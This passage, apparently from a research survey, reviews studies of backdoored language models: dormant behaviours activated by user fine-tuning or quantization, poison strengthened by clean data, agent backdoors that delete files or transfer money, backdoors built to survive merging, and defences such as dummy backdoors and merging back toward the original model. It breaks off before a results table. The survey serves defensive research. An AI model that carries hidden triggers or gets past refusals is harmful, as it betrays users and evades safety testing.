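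The drop may be due to overlap between the fine-tuning data and the trigger, even though the news task has little to do with programming or system prompts. Some of the articles were probably long enough to meet the trigger condition, and the training paired them with ordinary topic labels. If so, the user's data accidentally trained the model, in part, to ignore the trigger. Fine-tuning would seldom weaken a trigger made of rare words in this way, because the data would rarely contain those words.

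### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can itself trigger a dormant behaviour. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them. The attacker does not need to know what data the user will choose.

The experiments covered three behaviours. In the advertising scenario, the model mentions a fast-food company in its answers. In the jailbreak scenario, it complies with harmful requests, and in the over-refusal scenario, it declines harmless ones. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared in Llama 3.2 1B before and after fine-tuning on four public datasets. The "ordinary" rows show models that received the same fine-tuning but had no planted behaviour.

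| Behaviour and model | Before | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, tampered | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak, tampered | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Jailbreak, ordinary | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Over-refusal, tampered | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |
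| Over-refusal, ordinary | 2.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 3.1% | not tested |

For the jailbreak and the mathematics data, the interaction is (93.0 − 14.2) − (19.8 − 13.9), or about +73 points. Tampering alone barely changed the model's compliance and fine-tuning alone raised it by about 6 points, so nearly all of the increase comes from combining them.

The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning on stand-in data to find weights that produce good behaviour at first but bad behaviour after typical fine-tuning. The good behaviour then depends on fairly precise weight values, as it did in some of the unlearned models that recovered their knowledge when quantized. Quantizing the advertising model to 4 bits, without any fine-tuning, made it mention the company in 92% of its answers. With 8 bits, the rate stayed at 0.4%.

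The choice of fine-tuning data made a large difference. Training on general instructions activated neither the advertising nor the over-refusal. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a direct conflict, since those examples teach the model to answer everyday requests normally and the planted behaviour would disrupt those answers. Mathematics data exercises a narrower skill and leaves more of the planted behaviour intact. The same overlap between fine-tuning data and planted behaviour makes some backdoors fade.

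The user's training settings mattered too. Over five repetitions with the medical data, the advertising rate averaged 44% when the user updated all the weights but only 9% with LoRA. Doubling the learning rate reduced the advertising rate to under 1%, and cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced it to 5%. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to users' choices, which is too strong given how far the rates fell. Even so, an attacker who publishes a popular model needs the attack to work for only some of the people who fine-tune the model. The experiments cover models with up to 3 billion weights, because the method takes more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning.

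### Dormant backdoors in image models

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack in *Poison-then-Hide* on image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers a classifier can use. The attacker plants a backdoor with a conventional trigger, a faint pattern added to the picture, and then trains the encoder to stop responding to the pattern before release. The pattern has no effect until someone fine-tunes the encoder.

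In one experiment, the pattern was meant to make a satellite image classifier answer "parking lot". It worked 99.5% of the time before the hiding step, 0.01% at release and 87% after the user's fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues also tried the method from *Watch Your Steps* in this setting, and it reached only 22%. At release the encoder classified 2% of satellite images correctly, about what random guessing would achieve with 45 categories, so nobody could have properly tested it on satellite images at that stage.

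This attack requires a good guess about what the user will do. The attacker trains the model on the expected task alongside the backdoor, and versions that had learned the real task better tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning. The backdoor still worked 94% of the time when the user's satellite images came from a different collection than the attacker's. But when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user trained on handwritten digits, the pattern changed the answer in only 0.04% of cases, down from 45%. Sharing the same ten possible answers was not enough for the backdoor to survive.

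### When clean data strengthens poison

All of these attacks start with a model that someone has already tampered with, but harmless data can also help plant a behaviour in the first place. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that have little effect alone but create a backdoor when the same training run also includes clean examples.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another copy of the same model wrote, even if the text seems unrelated to it. They told a Qwen model with 8 billion weights to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data,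 the copy answered 72% of questions in German if the name appeared, and none otherwise.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German.
- Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4%.
- Removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine versions tested, including some that had exceeded 90%.
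- Replacing the clean lists with general instructions also reduced the rate to 0%.

In a training set of fixed size, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned. The model gave no German answers when all the examples were clean or all were poisoned.

In the poisoned data, every example has both the number task and the name, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training tends to link German to the task, because the task is a much larger part of each example and making that link takes a smaller change to the model. The link then has no visible effect in the tests, because the test questions don't involve lists of numbers. Clean lists show the same task without German, so the name is the only remaining difference between the examples with German and those without.

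They express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c), and c is much larger than a. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

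The same pattern appeared without subliminal learning. Training on outdated bird names made the Qwen model write like someone from the 19th century in 8% of answers containing the trigger, and adding current bird names raised this to 72%. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, clean examples raised the trigger's success rate from 10% to 61% on digits the experimenters had never poisoned.

A fourth experiment tested harmful behaviour, using poisoned examples in which a model gamed how its work was graded under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these alone, the Qwen model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one. The effect was much weaker than in the other experiments. Using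 general instructions as the clean data also raised the rate slightly, to 9.7%, so the clean data may not always need to match closely.

These results have limits. The regression model does not explain why a Gemma model trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists learned to answer in German without any clean data. Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA. In most runs that updated every weight instead, the German answers disappeared later in training.

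Clarke and colleagues also did not test clean data in a separate, later run. In Cui and colleagues' clean-up round, clean examples of the same task had the opposite effect, erasing most of the ordinary backdoors. This may be because a later run contains only clean examples, while a mixed run keeps showing the model poisoned ones too, which maintain the link to the trigger as the clean ones narrow it down.

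### Testing after the last change

A safety test run before fine-tuning can overstate or understate the risk the model poses afterwards. It would have shown a backdoor that worked every time in Zhan and colleagues' 30B agent, although only 7% of attacks succeeded after the user's training. It would also have shown nothing unusual in the dormant jailbreak model, which complied with 93% of harmful requests after training on mathematics. The test needs to come after the last modification and be repeated after any further change, including compression or merging.

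A repair is also a modification, and later training can partly undo it. When Jin and colleagues pruned their fine-tuned satellite classifier, the backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but the model also lost much of its accuracy. Further harmless training restored the accuracy but raised the backdoor's success rate to 48%.

Testing a fine-tuned model only on its new task can miss a planted behaviour. Wen and colleagues' backdoored model sorted news articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a clean model with the same training, but it still revealed its system prompt in about 40% of triggered cases. The safety results also need to be compared with those of an untampered model given the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on code data raised the ordinary Llama 3B model's compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 43%, so a higher rate after fine-tuning does not by itself indicate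 an attack.

Gloaguen and colleagues note that their dormant behaviours emerged within a few hundred training steps, early enough for a user to notice them before fine-tuning ends. They also suggest a quicker check in which the user quantizes the model to 4 bits or adds random noise to its weights, then tests it. They tried this only on the advertising behaviour in one small model, and an attacker who expected the check might be able to design around it.

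A test run after fine-tuning can still miss a behaviour that also needs a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues made a version of the advertising model whose planted behaviour stayed dormant until fine-tuning and then appeared only in response to a keyword. After fine-tuning on code, the model mentioned the company in 68% of answers when the keyword was present and in 0.1% when it was not.

Inspecting the training data has the same weakness if the inspector looks at each source separately. Someone who tested Clarke and colleagues' poisoned number lists by training a model on them alone would have found no German in its output. To catch the backdoor, they would have had to train on the full mixture and ask questions that included the right name.

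## Two backdoors in one model

When several parties modify a model in turn, it can pick up more than one backdoor. The backdoors might work independently, or they might strengthen or disrupt one another. If they depend on the same parts of the model, a defender who removes a known backdoor could also remove one that nobody has found.

### Triggers that coexist

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found almost no interference between triggers. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 3 billion weights on classification tasks, such as labelling reviews as positive or negative, and mixed in examples that paired a two-word name with the wrong label. The triggers worked between 88% and 99% of the time, and each trigger's rate differed by at most 1.5 points between models that learned it alone and models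 that learned three triggers at once. A name that was not in the poisoned examples produced the wrong label about 20% of the time, which is roughly the models' ordinary error rate.

All three triggers had the same goal, so this is evidence that several triggers can coexist, but not that several behaviours can. *Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four behaviours meant to be useful, each with its own trigger: refusing harmful requests, answering in a set style, stating a fixed identity and unlocking a restricted kind of answer. In a Llama and a Qwen model, all four worked almost perfectly together. In Gemma 2 9B, the unlocking behaviour became much less reliable when the model also had the other three. It had worked only 82% of the time by itself, the lowest rate for any behaviour in any of the four models tested, so a weakly learned backdoor may be the most likely to become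 less reliable when others are added.

Similar triggers can also reinforce one another. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained additional models on a first trigger plus others whose words had either similar or less similar representations in the model. The table shows how often the first trigger, or a damaged version of it, worked in the Llama model.

| Input | First trigger only | With similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
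|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| First word only | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| Twenty words inserted between the two | 44% | 86% | 46% |

The full trigger had little room to improve, but similar triggers made the damaged versions far more effective. The extra poisoned examples alone can't explain this, because the less similar triggers also came with extra examples and had almost no effect. The model seems to have learned a general pattern that covers all the similar triggers. This lets an attacker spread a trigger across a long text, but it also makes the backdoor easier to set off by accident. Here, an ordinary first name alone set it off 71% of the time.

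### Removing one backdoor can remove others

If backdoors were fully independent, removing one would leave the rest intact. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in six Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model had eight harmless backdoors in four classes. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

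For each backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on ordinary text in which that backdoor's trigger occasionally appeared, followed by a normal continuation. They also trained a control copy on text without triggers, then tested all eight backdoors in every copy.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the 8B Llama model, the French backdoor stopped working after the removal of the German one or either of the case-changing ones. Removing the French backdoor also suppressed the case-changing ones, so most of these effects ran in both directions. The control training left the backdoors working, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause. General ability scores stayed within about a point of the control's in most models, so a general loss of ability does not explain the suppression either.

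The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, as they still worked nearly every time after backdoors from other classes were removed. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor, however, weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than backdoors that use a change of language or tone.

The models may partly have learned to ignore any odd sequence of three rare words, since all the triggers had that form. But this can't fully explain the results, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived. In a small check, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of emoji. Removing that backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. These two backdoors had not strongly affected each other in the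 main experiment either, so it remains unclear how much removing one backdoor weakens others with a different kind of trigger.

### Measuring the overlap

To explain why some removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changed inside the model. They looked at two kinds of component: attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process the information at each word. For each component c, they measured how far its activation moved during removal i, averaged over texts containing one particular trigger. Call this dᵢ(c). The cross activation shift distance between removals i and j is

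Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|

where the sum runs over all components. A small distance means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts.

In an invented model with three components, removing the French backdoor moves the components by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on texts containing the French trigger. On the same texts, removing the German backdoor moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, a distance of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the French removal. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor moves them by 0.1, 0.2 and 0, a distance of 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.9 from the French removal. On this account, removing the German backdoor should also suppress the French one, but removing the fixed-sentence backdoor should not.

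The real measurements fit this pattern. As a removal progressed, the other backdoors kept working until the distance fell to a certain level, and then their success rates dropped sharply. The rank correlation between the distance and a backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

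This correlation is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. For the French backdoor, for example, the distance is calculated on texts that contain the trigger, and the reference is a model that no longer responds to it. Any training that stops the backdoor from working will probably make the activations on those texts resemble the reference model's, so the small distance could be a result of the suppression rather than its cause. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals that push a component equally far in different directions could appear identical.

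### A dummy backdoor as a defence

These results suggest a way to disable a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors rely on enough of the same internal mechanisms, the hidden one should also stop working.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether different backdoors change a model's activations in similar ways. At each layer, they calculated the trigger-activated change:

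mean activation with the trigger − mean activation without it

They took both averages over the same 50 prompts, which cancels out much of what is specific to any one prompt. They then compared the changes from two triggers by cosine similarity. If one trigger changes two activations by (2, 1) and another changes them by (1, 2), the similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. This measure depends only on direction, unlike the distance that Bouger and colleagues use.

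All the backdoors in this comparison made the model comply with harmful requests. Their triggers were of three types: an inserted string, a literary style and a sentence structure. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between two triggers of the same type and typically 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types. Similarity varied much more in the early layers.

Two backdoors with the same goal produce similar answers, which could make their activations similar even if they worked differently. Iwahana and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they looked at prompts where the two triggers led to quite different answers. The similarity stayed high, but there were only 4 such prompts out of 99. Second, they compared the backdoors with an ordinary jailbreak, which is text that makes a model comply without any backdoor. In 16 cases where the jailbreak's answers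 closely matched the backdoors' answers, the jailbreak's activation changes were less similar to the backdoors' changes than the two backdoors' changes were to each other. Both results suggest that the backdoors share a mechanism, though the samples are small.

The defence worked well. The table shows how often each hidden trigger made a model comply with harmful requests before Iwahana and colleagues added the dummy backdoor, after they added it and after they removed it. The dummy trigger was always an inserted string, different from the attacker's.

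| Hidden trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 84% → 81% → 1% | 85% → 88% → 1% | 78% → 89% → 0% |
| Literary style | 93% → 92% → 7% | 88% → 94% → 3% | 87% → 92% → 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% → 80% → 2% | 75% → 80% → 1% | 55% → 62% → 0% |

The removal examples never contained the hidden trigger, yet its success rate fell to 7% or less in every case. Realignment without a dummy trigger left the Llama model's three backdoors with success rates of 58%, 88% and 24%. Adding and removing the dummy trigger took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Helpfulness scores improved or barely changed, except in Mistral, where they fell by about half a point out of ten.

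The literary-style backdoor's 87–93% success may be partly due to the style itself rather than the backdoor training. In another experiment, the dummy trigger was a second literary style. Before any training on that style, the models already complied with 72–86% of harmful requests written in it, including models whose hidden backdoor used an inserted string. Rewriting a request in an unusual style may therefore be enough to get past a model's refusals, or may garble the request so that the model no longer identifies it as harmful.

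### Knowing the attacker's goal

The dummy defence assumes that the defender knows what the hidden backdoor does, though not what triggers it. Iwahana and colleagues tested the defence when this assumption was false, using a hidden backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests and a dummy that made it insult the user. Removing the dummy lowered the hidden backdoor's success rate only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and did not lower it in Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies that cause different behaviours, but a language model can misbehave in too many ways for any set of dummies to cover.

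The examples used for removal may be part of the problem. If the dummy backdoor makes the model insult the user, the examples contain polite answers to harmless questions but no refusals of harmful requests. The model would need to relearn those refusals.

A related defence does not require knowing the attacker's goal. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, took training data that an attacker had already poisoned and added four defensive triggers, each paired with a meaningless string of words. They then trained the model to prefer normal answers when those triggers appeared. The attacker's backdoor, which made the model rude or abusive, initially succeeded 49–96% of the time across two models and four kinds of trigger. The defence reduced this to below 1% in every case, whereas fine-tuning on clean examples alone left it between 31% and 95% for three of the four kinds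 of trigger. The defence also reduced the share of ordinary instructions that the Qwen model followed correctly, from 78–85% to 77–81%. An unpoisoned model followed 90% correctly.

It is unclear why Kim and Lee succeeded with a mismatched goal when Iwahana and colleagues mostly failed. Both added the defensive triggers during the same training as the attack, so timing does not explain the difference. Kim and Lee used four triggers instead of one, and their training explicitly penalised the planted answers. Their attacker also aimed to make the model rude, which a defence can counter just by making it answer normally, whereas countering a jailbreak backdoor means making the model refuse again.

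### One backdoor after another

In most of these experiments, the model learned the backdoors in a single training run. When an attacker trains a backdoor into a model that someone else has already backdoored, the later training could overwrite the earlier backdoor. Three sets of experiments cover this case.

The developers of the Gaperon models planted harmless French and German triggers during pretraining so that researchers could study them. Bouger and colleagues later added six more backdoors in a short training run. In the 8B model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, one of the six added later. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both language backdoors. Backdoors planted at very different stages of training can therefore share enough of the model's internal mechanisms that removing one weakens or removes another.

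The dummy defence also tests whether a second backdoor displaces the first, because the models in the table already had a backdoor when the dummy was added. The dummy did not displace the original backdoor, whose success rate rose in seven of the nine cases, by up to 11 points. With 99 test prompts and one training run per case, however, even the largest rise is close to the margin of error.

Tool-using agents behaved differently. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* planted one backdoor in a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, then added a second. Triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the planted actions included deleting files and transferring money. The second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases, left it intact in about 15% and left it partly intact in about 10%. In the remaining 19% or so, the first backdoor's trigger still worked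 but set off the second backdoor's action. For example, a location that used to make the agent delete a file might now make it transfer money.

Whether the two backdoors have the same goal may explain much of the difference. The dummy and the hidden backdoor both made the model comply with harmful requests, so training on one did not require the model to unlearn the other. The agents' second backdoor usually triggered a different action, which could replace the old one. But a shared goal does not always protect the older backdoor. When Iwahana and colleagues used backdoors that made a Mistral model insult the user, adding a dummy lowered one hidden backdoor's success rate from 96% to 32%.

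Training the agents to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the surviving original backdoors. When the agents had learned several backdoors together, removing one whose trigger was known reduced the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases, even though their actions differed. In every backdoor, the agent noticed a trigger, announced it, carried out an unrelated task and then returned to the user's request. This shared pattern may explain why removal worked across different actions here, despite the poor results of a mismatched dummy.

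None of this establishes whether an existing backdoor makes another one easier to plant, but Iwahana and colleagues' results suggest that it might. A Llama model with a backdoor triggered by one inserted string complied with 33% of harmful requests containing the dummy string, which it had never seen, compared with 5% when there was no trigger. After training on the dummy string, the rate was 79%. The rate also reached 79% in the Llama model whose hidden trigger was a literary style, although it had started at only 9%. The higher starting rate did not produce a stronger backdoor, though it might have reduced the number of examples needed. Calculating the interaction would also require a model with only the dummy-string backdoor.

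### Separate recognition, shared execution

Two backdoors can coexist in a model and still be vulnerable to the same removal if the model detects their triggers separately but acts on them through the same later steps. Each trigger then works without disturbing the other, but disabling the shared steps disables both backdoors.

Studies of the Gaperon models support this account. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran the models on texts with a fake trigger and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from texts containing the real trigger. A component carried information about the trigger if replacing its activations made the model more likely to switch language. The models assembled information about the whole trigger within the first quarter of their layers. The researchers also identified the ten attention heads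 that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the same language. Between three and six heads appeared in both sets, far more than expected by chance. In the 8B model, the French and German triggers shared at least five of their ten heads.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger in more detail and found that the sharing is not continuous. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words into a signal. Through much of the middle of the model, a simple classifier trained to tell French from English activations labels that signal as English, even though disrupting it there stops the switch to French. The feed-forward block in the last layer then turns the signal into French words, and accounts for about 63% of the effect. A defence that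 looks for signs of French inside the model could therefore miss the trigger until the very end.

Results from other models fit the same broad pattern. The activation changes that Iwahana and colleagues measured became more alike after the early layers. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned Llama model by resetting and retraining the feed-forward blocks in 21 of its 28 layers. When they left the last seven layers unchanged, the triggers' average success fell from 90% to 34%, but when they left the first seven unchanged, it fell only to 49%. The first layers therefore seem to matter more than the last for recognising these triggers. But the direct evidence for a shared pathway comes mainly from one family of models and one harmless behaviour, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way.

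If removal breaks only the later steps, the model may still recognise the trigger. In the agent experiments, one kind of removal taught the model to acknowledge the second trigger and then decline the planted task. All three models examined after this training still announced the trigger every time but almost never carried out the task. The design partly explains this separation between recognising a trigger and acting on it, since the original poisoned examples had taught the agents to announce each trigger before acting. But after a defence that had never used the original trigger, a model that no longer responded to that trigger still had traces of it in its middle layers. Later training might reconnect such a trigger to a harmful action, as some backdoors in earlier experiments returned after seeming to disappear, but the agent experiments did not test this.

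An attacker who expects a dummy backdoor could also try to avoid the shared steps. Bouger et al. and Iwahana et al. both note that someone could design a backdoor whose activation changes differ from those of likely dummies, but neither group tested such an attack. The fixed-sentence backdoors already resisted being removed along with other kinds of backdoor, although nobody had designed them to.

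## Merging models that were modified separately

In the experiments described so far, each change started from the weights left by the previous one. Merging combines changes that people made to separate copies of a model, often without knowing about one another. The practice is common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) count more than 160 merged derivatives of a single Qwen model on Hugging Face in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*. A merge can preserve a model's refusals, restore refusals that fine-tuning weakened, pass on a backdoor, or produce a harmful model from components that all seemed safe.

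### The arithmetic of merging

A model's change is its weights minus the weights from which all the copies started. Let W₀ be the shared starting weights, and W₁, W₂ and so on the weights of the modified copies. The simplest common method, task arithmetic, scales each change and adds it back to the start:

merged weights = W₀ + c₁(W₁ − W₀) + c₂(W₂ − W₀) + …

The person doing the merge chooses the scaling factors c. With two copies and both factors set to ½, the result is the plain average.

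Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, and training raises it to 1.4 in one copy of the model and lowers it to 0.7 in the other. Averaging the two copies gives 1.05, so the changes nearly cancel, and any behaviour that depended on either may disappear.

*TIES-Merging* (2023), a sign-resolving method, first discards the smallest changes in each copy. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total and averages only the changes with that sign, as described in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). In the example, the total is +0.1, so the method keeps +0.4 and ignores −0.3. The merged weight is 1.4 before any further scaling.

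A third copy that lowers the same weight by 0.2 would reverse this outcome. The total change becomes −0.1, so the method averages only the negative changes, −0.3 and −0.2, and the merged weight is 0.75. Whether a planted change survives can therefore depend on the other models in the merge, which the attacker usually doesn't choose. Another method, DARE, drops a random share of each copy's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it drops half of them, a change of +0.4 becomes either 0 or +0.8.

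Changes to separate parts of a network need not conflict. If one copy of a model changes only the first layer and another changes only the tenth, adding both changes to the original model preserves each exactly, while averaging the copies halves each change. LoRA adapters often modify separate layers, because whoever trains an adapter chooses which layers it modifies. The resulting behaviours can still affect each other, because changing the first layer alters the activations that reach the tenth.

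All of this depends on the shared starting point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the units inside a network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. The same position may therefore have unrelated roles in two networks that developers trained from scratch. Fine-tuned copies of one model keep these roles aligned and usually stay close together. For two trained copies with weights W₁ and W₂, the loss of their average exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most

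(L/8) ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

where ‖W₁ − W₂‖ is the distance between the copies and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance makes the bound four times as large.

The same reasoning applies to a loss that measures compliance with harmful requests. If two safe copies have similar weights and this loss changes gently between them, their average should also be safe. An attacker can look for weights where the loss changes steeply.

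### Safe models that stay safe

Merged models can keep refusing harmful requests. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) made five copies of each of six chat models and fine-tuned each copy on a different harmless dataset of general instructions, code or mathematics. They then merged each model's copies in all ten possible pairs and sent the merged models harmful requests. Average compliance across the ten pairs was close to zero for all six models. The separate copies had also refused almost all harmful requests, so merging preserved refusals that fine-tuning had left intact.

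That result covers only plain requests. Zhe and colleagues also searched for text that, when added to a harmful request, would make merged models comply. They developed the text on merges of three copies and tested it on merges of the other two. It worked 61–89% of the time on those merges, but only 27–51% of the time on single fine-tuned copies. They conclude that merging exposes a weakness inherited from the shared starting model. However, text developed on merged models may transfer better to other merged models, so the comparison probably overstates how much weakness merging adds.

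*LED-Merging* (2025) reports that merging a safety-trained model with one fine-tuned for mathematics unintentionally produced a model that is good at mathematics but answers harmful requests. The two kinds of training may have moved some of the same weights in opposite directions, as in the example of +0.4 and −0.3. The mathematics model may also have been weak at refusing harmful requests before the merge, whereas every copy that Zhe and colleagues merged refused them. The method proposed in *LED-Merging* identifies the neurons that matter most for safety and tries to balance them against those needed for other skills.

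### Merging a model with its original

A merge can also repair safety. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on four ordinary tasks, then merged each result with the original instruct model. The original contributes no change of its own, so the formula reduces to

merged weights = W₀ + λ(W₁ − W₀)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The merge simply shrinks the change that fine-tuning made.

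The table gives results for the original, fine-tuned and merged models, in that order. The last two columns show compliance with two public sets of harmful requests.

| Task | Task score | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 → 0.68 → 0.69 | 0% → 4.3% → 0.6% | 1.2% → 14.8% → 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 0.52 → 0.57 → 0.57 | 0% → 30.1% → 0.3% | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Code | 0.72 → 0.74 → 0.75 | 0% → 2.3% → 0.7% | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% |
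| Tool use | 0.93 → 0.96 → 0.96 | 0% → 0.8% → 0.8% | 1.2% → 3.5% → 2.4% |

The merged models kept all of the improvement on their tasks. Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone, and values of about 0.5 to 0.6 worked best. Roughly half of the medical fine-tuning was enough for the medical task but too little to disable most refusals, so behaviour evidently does not change in proportion to the weights. The medical score is coarse, though, because it measures only how closely the model's answers resemble reference answers.

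The repair worked less well in other cases. On Gemma 2B, merging lowered compliance from 7.0% to 4.6% on one test and barely changed it on the other. On the medical version of Llama 3 8B, simple averaging left HEx-PHI compliance at 4%, while DARE and another more elaborate method left it at 23–24%. Farn and colleagues selected λ separately for these methods, so some of the gap may reflect how much each merge shrank the change.

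They tested only harmless fine-tuning and say that contaminated training data remains to be studied. The same arithmetic would shrink an abliteration edit or a backdoor, but the smaller change may still be large enough to work. The person making the repair also needs to know which model was the original and to trust it.

Later methods try to restore safety without weakening the useful part of the fine-tuning. *EnchTable* (2025) transfers safety from a separate safety-trained model with the same architecture, without needing the fine-tuned model's training data. *LSSF* (2026) starts from a model made unsafe by harmful fine-tuning and reverses that change. It then extracts the safety-related part, which takes up only a few directions in the weights, and adds it to the model that needs repair. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026)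 works like abliteration in reverse, writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

### Backdoors that survive a merge

If merging dilutes harmless changes, it should dilute backdoors too. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in one of four models, then merged the four. The backdoor worked every time before the merge and never afterwards, whichever of four merging methods they used. They point out that a language model writes one word at a time, so a slight disturbance early in a planted response can disrupt everything after it. An older attack, designed for merged image classifiers and adapted to language models, had success rates of 6–74% after merging.

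Li and colleagues merged two LoRA adapters without further training. One was trained for question answering and changed only the model's attention layers. The other carried a jailbreak backdoor and changed only the feed-forward blocks. Because the changes did not overlap, there was little to dilute the backdoor. The design came from *LoRATK* (2024).

On Qwen 4B Instruct, adding the backdoored adapter lowered the refusal rate on 99 harmful requests from 98–99% to 9–10%, depending on the kind of trigger. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell only from 73.4% to 72.5%.

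The Llama result adds little, because that model refused at most 2% of the same requests before the merge. The Qwen result is more informative, but Li and colleagues don't give a refusal rate without the trigger, so the merge may have weakened refusals in general. They also don't give the backdoor's success rate before merging, so although the behaviour clearly appears in the merged model, we can't calculate what share of it survived.

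Zhang, He and colleagues also built a backdoor that can survive overlap. They designed it to withstand merging without knowing which other models or which merging method the user would choose. It succeeded 99–100% of the time across the same four methods, and 84% of the time when the other models started from a slightly different version of the base model. Another version of the attack made merged models easier to jailbreak without a trigger. Its success rate fell from 88% to 64% as the number of merged models rose to five.

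Some of the defences that Zhang, He and colleagues tested had a real effect. Limiting the size of each model's change reduced the backdoor's success from 99% to 80%, then 41%, then 0% as the limit became stricter. At the strictest limit, the merged model's average task score was 112% of the base model's, compared with 123% for a clean merge. They call this loss of performance prohibitive, but a cautious user might accept it, since the merged model still outperformed the base. The same limit was less effective against other attacks and left the jailbreak attack working 30% of the time. Fine-tuning the supplied model on clean examples before the merge barely affected the backdoor, which still worked 98% of the time.

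### Components that become harmful together

A backdoor that survives merging is already present in one of the original models, so a tester who knew the trigger could find it before the merge. Other attacks produce behaviour that appears only after merging, much as ordinary fine-tuning can activate a dormant behaviour.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered pairs of models from three families so that each model would keep most of its refusals but the merged model would lose them. The attack uses no trigger. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered.

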